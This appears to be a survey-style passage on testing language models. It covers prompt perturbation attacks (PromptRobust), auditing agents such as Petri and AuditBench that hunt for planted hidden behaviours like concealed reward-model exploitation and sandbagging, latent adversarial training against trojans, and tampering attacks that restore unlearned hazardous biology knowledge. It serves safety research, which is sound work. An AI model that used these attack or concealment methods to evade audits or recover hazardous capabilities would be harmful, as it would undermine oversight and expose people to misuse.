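The simplest way to bound a change to a text is to limit the edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Edit distance does not measure changes in meaning well. Changing "now" to "not" takes one edit and can reverse an instruction, while "Calculate the answer" and "Work out the result" mean the same but are many edits apart.

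Testers can instead limit the change in meaning, as estimated by a sentence encoder. This is a network that turns each text into a list of numbers. If $u$ and $v$ are the lists for the old and new texts, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A tester might accept only changes that score at least 0.8. But an encoder can give a high score to two texts that a person would read differently.

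A true norm bound is possible inside the model. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes the embeddings through many layers that each compute new activations. A tester can add small amounts to any of these numbers and search with projected gradient descent, just as with pixels. Let $f$ be the layers before the perturbation and $g$ the layers after it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the search as

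$$\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, y\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $y$ the desired output.

The perturbed numbers usually don't correspond to any text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has only 100,000 possible token embeddings, scattered through a space with thousands of dimensions, so almost every point near one of them belongs to no token. Casper and colleagues note that some activations deeper in the network can't arise from any real input. When Dunn and colleagues perturbed the layers of an image generator, the remaining layers still produced a picture that a person could check. With a language model, the tester has no perturbed text to read and has to assume that the original answer is still correct.

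| What the tester limits | Is the correct answer unchanged? | Could a user type the new input? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edited characters | Usually for typos, but one letter can reverse the meaning | Yes |
| Replacement of words by near-synonyms | Often, depending on the word and its context | Yes |
| Similarity according to a sentence encoder | Often, but the encoder makes mistakes | Yes |
| Size of the change to embeddings | Assumed, with no text to check | Almost never |
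| Size of the change to activations | Assumed, with no text to check | Usually not |

None of these limits guarantees that the correct answer stays the same. *AEON* (2022) reports that existing tools for testing language software produce texts with the wrong label or unnatural wording, causing false alarms.

### PromptRobust

In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied limits on text changes at a large scale. They altered the instruction given to a model, such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text", and left the text itself unchanged. One altered instruction can cause errors on hundreds of texts, much as a universal perturbation does on images. Their benchmark was originally called PromptBench, but that name now refers to a general software library for evaluating language models, described in *PromptBench* (2023).

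Their seven attacks made typos, replaced words, appended irrelevant text or reworded the instruction. One typo attack allowed up to 30 edits, about a third of the characters in a typical instruction of 90. The word attacks required a sentence similarity of at least 0.8 or 0.84. Many of the attacks searched for harmful changes using the model's outputs, so they were bounded and adaptive at once. Zhu and colleagues measured the damage as a relative drop:

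$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the altered instruction}}{\text{performance with the original}}.$$

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a drop of 25%. The table gives the averages over 13 datasets.

| Change to the instruction | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Typos | 17–21% |
| Replaced words | 31–33% |
| Irrelevant text at the end | 11–12% |
| Rewording by way of another language | 22% |

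The average drop was 69% for Vicuna (an open model of the time), 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with the instructions they had found for ChatGPT, because searching against GPT-4 itself would have cost too much. Such instructions generally did much less damage to a second model than to the one they were made for, so GPT-4's low figure may come partly from the lack of adaptation.

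Five people compared 100 altered instructions with the originals and found at least 85% acceptable. One rejected instruction read "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'" where the original had "choose". A model that does badly with that instruction hasn't necessarily failed. Leaving out the unacceptable instructions didn't change the study's conclusions.

### Are current models still sensitive to wording?

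Early chat models' performance could depend heavily on the wording of their instructions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for one version of Llama 2. But part of the sensitivity researchers reported came from how they scored the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the apparent sensitivity to scoring by the probability of fixed answers and to rigid answer matching, which marks correct answers wrong if they are phrased unexpectedly. They conclude that modern models are more robust to changes in prompt template than researchers had believed.

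Language models are still sensitive to changes in their input. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that 28 of 34 models did worse on reworded versions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that every model it tested, including commercial frontier models, was sensitive to some changes, and that changes to the surface form of the text mattered most.

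*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared four models' choices on 262 prompts about what to protect first with their choices on paraphrases that two judges had approved. No model's choices shifted by a statistically reliable amount. The researchers selected the paraphrases without seeing the tested models' answers, so the result applies to typical rewordings, not the most harmful ones.

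A model's average accuracy across rewordings can be much higher than the share of questions it answers correctly under every rewording. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly under each of ten rewordings, and its errors are independent across rewordings. Its average accuracy is 90%, but it answers only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the questions correctly under all ten. Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be higher. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) argues that researchers usually build paraphrases to preserve meaning and vary the language, without looking for the ones that expose unstable facts. Searching for valid paraphrases that cause errors would bring text tests closer to AutoAttack.

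### From suggested tests to investigator agents

Rewording existing questions tests a model only on the subjects those questions mention. AdaTest, a tool from 2022, helps people find new subjects to test. A language model proposes short tests on a topic, the system under test answers them, and a person judges the answers and keeps the informative ones. The language model then uses that selection to propose more tests or related topics. AdaVision later applied a similar loop to images.

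*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) shows an extended version of AdaTest being used on a program that rates sentences as positive or negative. After the auditor moved from professions in general to sanitation work, the program wrongly rated four of six sentences as negative, which points to a fault that the auditor can name and explore further. The extended version also lets the auditor answer "Not sure", which the original did not, so doubtful cases don't have to be marked as passes or failures. According to the survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), AdaTest made users five to ten times as effective at finding bugs.

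Later systems automate most of the testing process with a language model. Transluce, a research organisation, built investigator agents that start from a written description of a behaviour, such as making a particular false statement, and write prompts intended to elicit it. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes training them first on examples and then in repeated further rounds. A second language model judges whether each response shows the behaviour. This search is useful when the tester already knows which behaviour to look for.

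Anthropic's Petri is more open-ended. An auditing agent expands a short instruction into a multi-turn conversation, choosing each message after reading the tested model's last reply, and a judge scores the transcript. Anthropic's Bloom generates whole behavioural evaluations from similar starting points. Unlike the seeds of a norm-bounded test, the starting instructions have no known correct answer.

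### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Researchers have tested these auditors as they tested image generators, by planting faults and seeing who finds them. In 2025, Marks and others trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human auditors identified the objective. People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

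Later that year, Bricken and others made the game repeatable by replacing the people with agents, which they tested on the same model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended this approach to a much more varied set of models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only under a particular condition. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but behaves normally with everyone else. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. The models often revealed the behaviours when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using a weaker and a stronger method. Combining the two ways of planting with the two methods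 of preventing disclosure gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

The auditor, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, wasn't told the behaviour. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if a language-model classifier classified any of the guesses as matching the behaviour. The auditor ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

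| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and batches of varied prompts from a second model (three versions) | 51.6–58.0% |
| Conversation and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The batches helped because the agent seldom explored widely on its own. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one of the same sampling techniques without the second model, it didn't use the technique at all in two thirds of the runs. But the best result depends on how they planted the behaviour. The most successful tool has the model continue raw text, which suits models trained on documents, and it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on those models. On models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary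 conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Overall success rates also don't show which faults each method finds. The agent identified a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts and 17 without them. It identified a planted concern with animal welfare in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 without. Petri used its standard starting instructions, many of which involve sabotage, and these steered the agent towards some behaviours and away from others. As with any measure of fault-class coverage, a different list of planted behaviours could have changed which method did better.

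Finding evidence of a failure wasn't always enough to identify it. Petri's summaries described one model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery. People who looked at images synthesised to reveal trojans had similar trouble naming the cause.

### False alarms and fallible judges

AuditBench's success rate doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so an agent can make nine and still succeed with the tenth. An agent that always listed ten common complaints about chatbots, including flattery, could identify the flattering model without talking to it. False leads also waste the agent's time. With the tool that pushed models towards honesty, models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent then investigated it.

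Audits need control models that lack the behaviour the auditors are looking for. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) included three in a game where the auditors had to spot models that deliberately underperform. One of the controls overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, which might make an auditor suspicious. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also included a control with no planted behaviour.

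Even when researchers plant faults in a model, they don't have a complete list of its faults. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for unplanned behaviour and found that some models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's next message. They traced this to a mistake in the training data, corrected it and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an auditor who reported this fault would have gained no credit, because it wasn't one of the planted faults.

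In most of these studies, a language model judges whether a test has found a failure, because there are too many conversations for people to read. In AuditBench, the final judgement is fairly easy because the classifier is given the true description and only has to compare the guesses with it. In a real audit, the judge has no such description and must decide whether a response is harmful, false or merely odd.

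Small error rates matter when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a failure, and the judge flags 95% of those but also 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 95 failures and 198 harmless conversations, so about two thirds of its flags are false alarms. A search that optimises for the judge's verdict makes this worse, because it can learn to produce conversations that the judge misclassifies. If people checked random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, they would be able to measure both false alarms and missed failures.

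The judge also affects which conversations a tester sees. For AuditBench, Petri ran about 318 conversations with each model, and the researchers kept the 50 that its judge scored as most concerning or bizarre. A subtle bias could appear in many of the other conversations without being obvious in any one of them.

### Training on bounded internal perturbations

Perturbing activations can help with faults that no known input reveals. Latent adversarial training searches for the worst small change to a hidden layer's activations, then trains the model to behave correctly despite it. Casper and colleagues reason that hidden layers represent concepts more compactly than raw inputs, so a small change there may trigger a fault that is hard to trigger through the input.

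Researchers planted trojans in several models, then trained the models further on data without the triggers. In an image classifier, perturbing a hidden layer gave a better trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to 18 unfamiliar attacks than perturbing pixels did. Perturbing the hidden layer also removed trojans triggered by pasted patches more effectively, but for trojans triggered by natural objects its advantage was only 1.5%, measured by the area under the trade-off curve.

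The gains on text were smaller and less consistent. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, hidden-layer perturbations improved on embedding perturbations by about 1% on the same kind of measure. For Llama 2, hidden-layer perturbations removed trojans better when the researchers trained on one collection of conversations and worse when they trained on another, even though the trojans were identical. Every method had some settings that made the trojans harder to remove.

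Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by comparing ordinary and robust performance across layers. A developer who doesn't know what faults a model has can't measure robustness to them, and so would find it harder to choose the right layer. The size of the perturbation is also hard to interpret, because nobody can say what a given distance means in words. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that directs the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours.

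In the image experiment, training against norm-bounded pixel changes improved robustness to the unfamiliar attacks in some cases but made most networks less robust to them. This adds to the mixed evidence on whether pixel robustness carries over.

### Does tampering predict failures from ordinary inputs?

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's response to internal changes helps predict its response to text inputs. They took 65 versions of one Llama 3 model that had been trained to forget hazardous biology and measured how far 11 attacks restored each version's score on a multiple-choice test. Five attacks used only text, and six tampered with the model's embeddings, activations or weights.

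Text attacks tended to succeed more often on models where tampering also succeeded, whether the tampering perturbed embeddings or activations, deleted some weights, or trained the model further on harmless text. Adding tampering results to text results improved predictions of the worst text attack's success, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors. However, the 65 model versions aren't independent, because most are successive stages of the same eight training runs.

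Further training on relevant material gave a cautious estimate of how much knowledge text attacks could restore. The stronger of two training attacks restored at least as much as the best text attack in 64 of the 65 model versions. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private text attack that most of the researchers hadn't seen. The estimate held for 60 versions, but the correlations weakened. Deleting weights and training on harmless text still clearly predicted the private attack's success. The evidence is weaker for perturbing embeddings or activations, which are the closest counterparts of a norm-bounded test.

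A cautious estimate of what text attacks can recover can be far too high. One forgetting method lowered the model's score on the biology test from 70% to 26%, close to guessing. The best text attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, so the knowledge was evidently still in the model. This counts as a failure if anyone can download and modify the model. If users can reach it only through text, the result is a warning that a better prompt might exist, though none has been found.

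Che and colleagues ran a similar experiment on nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Again, tampering with a model by training it further tended to succeed at least as often as attacking it with text. With so few models, they found no clear evidence that the success rates of the two kinds of attack were reliably correlated.

### No comparison on equal terms

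No published study appears to compare a bounded prompt test with an adaptive investigator on the same language model and with the same budget. Che and colleagues ran every attack on the same models, but the tampering attacks took less computation than the strongest text attacks, and the text attacks weren't conversations by an investigator. AuditBench gave its agent the same limit on how much it could write with every set of tools but didn't include a bounded test. *AdaT²* (2026) compares three test generators on airline and retail agents by how many planted violations of company policy they detect, and also checks the accuracy of the verdicts, but all three write new tests, so it doesn't cover small perturbations.

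The AuditBench models would suit an experiment comparing the two kinds of test, and some results are easy to predict. Adding typos to a question about cooking won't reveal that a model favours researchers from Anthropic, because neither version of the question mentions them. A test that only checks whether the answer stays the same would also miss flattery, because the model flatters the user both with and without the typo. An investigator who writes fluent English may never try the misspelling that makes a model misread an instruction, but nobody has tested this by planting a fault of that kind.
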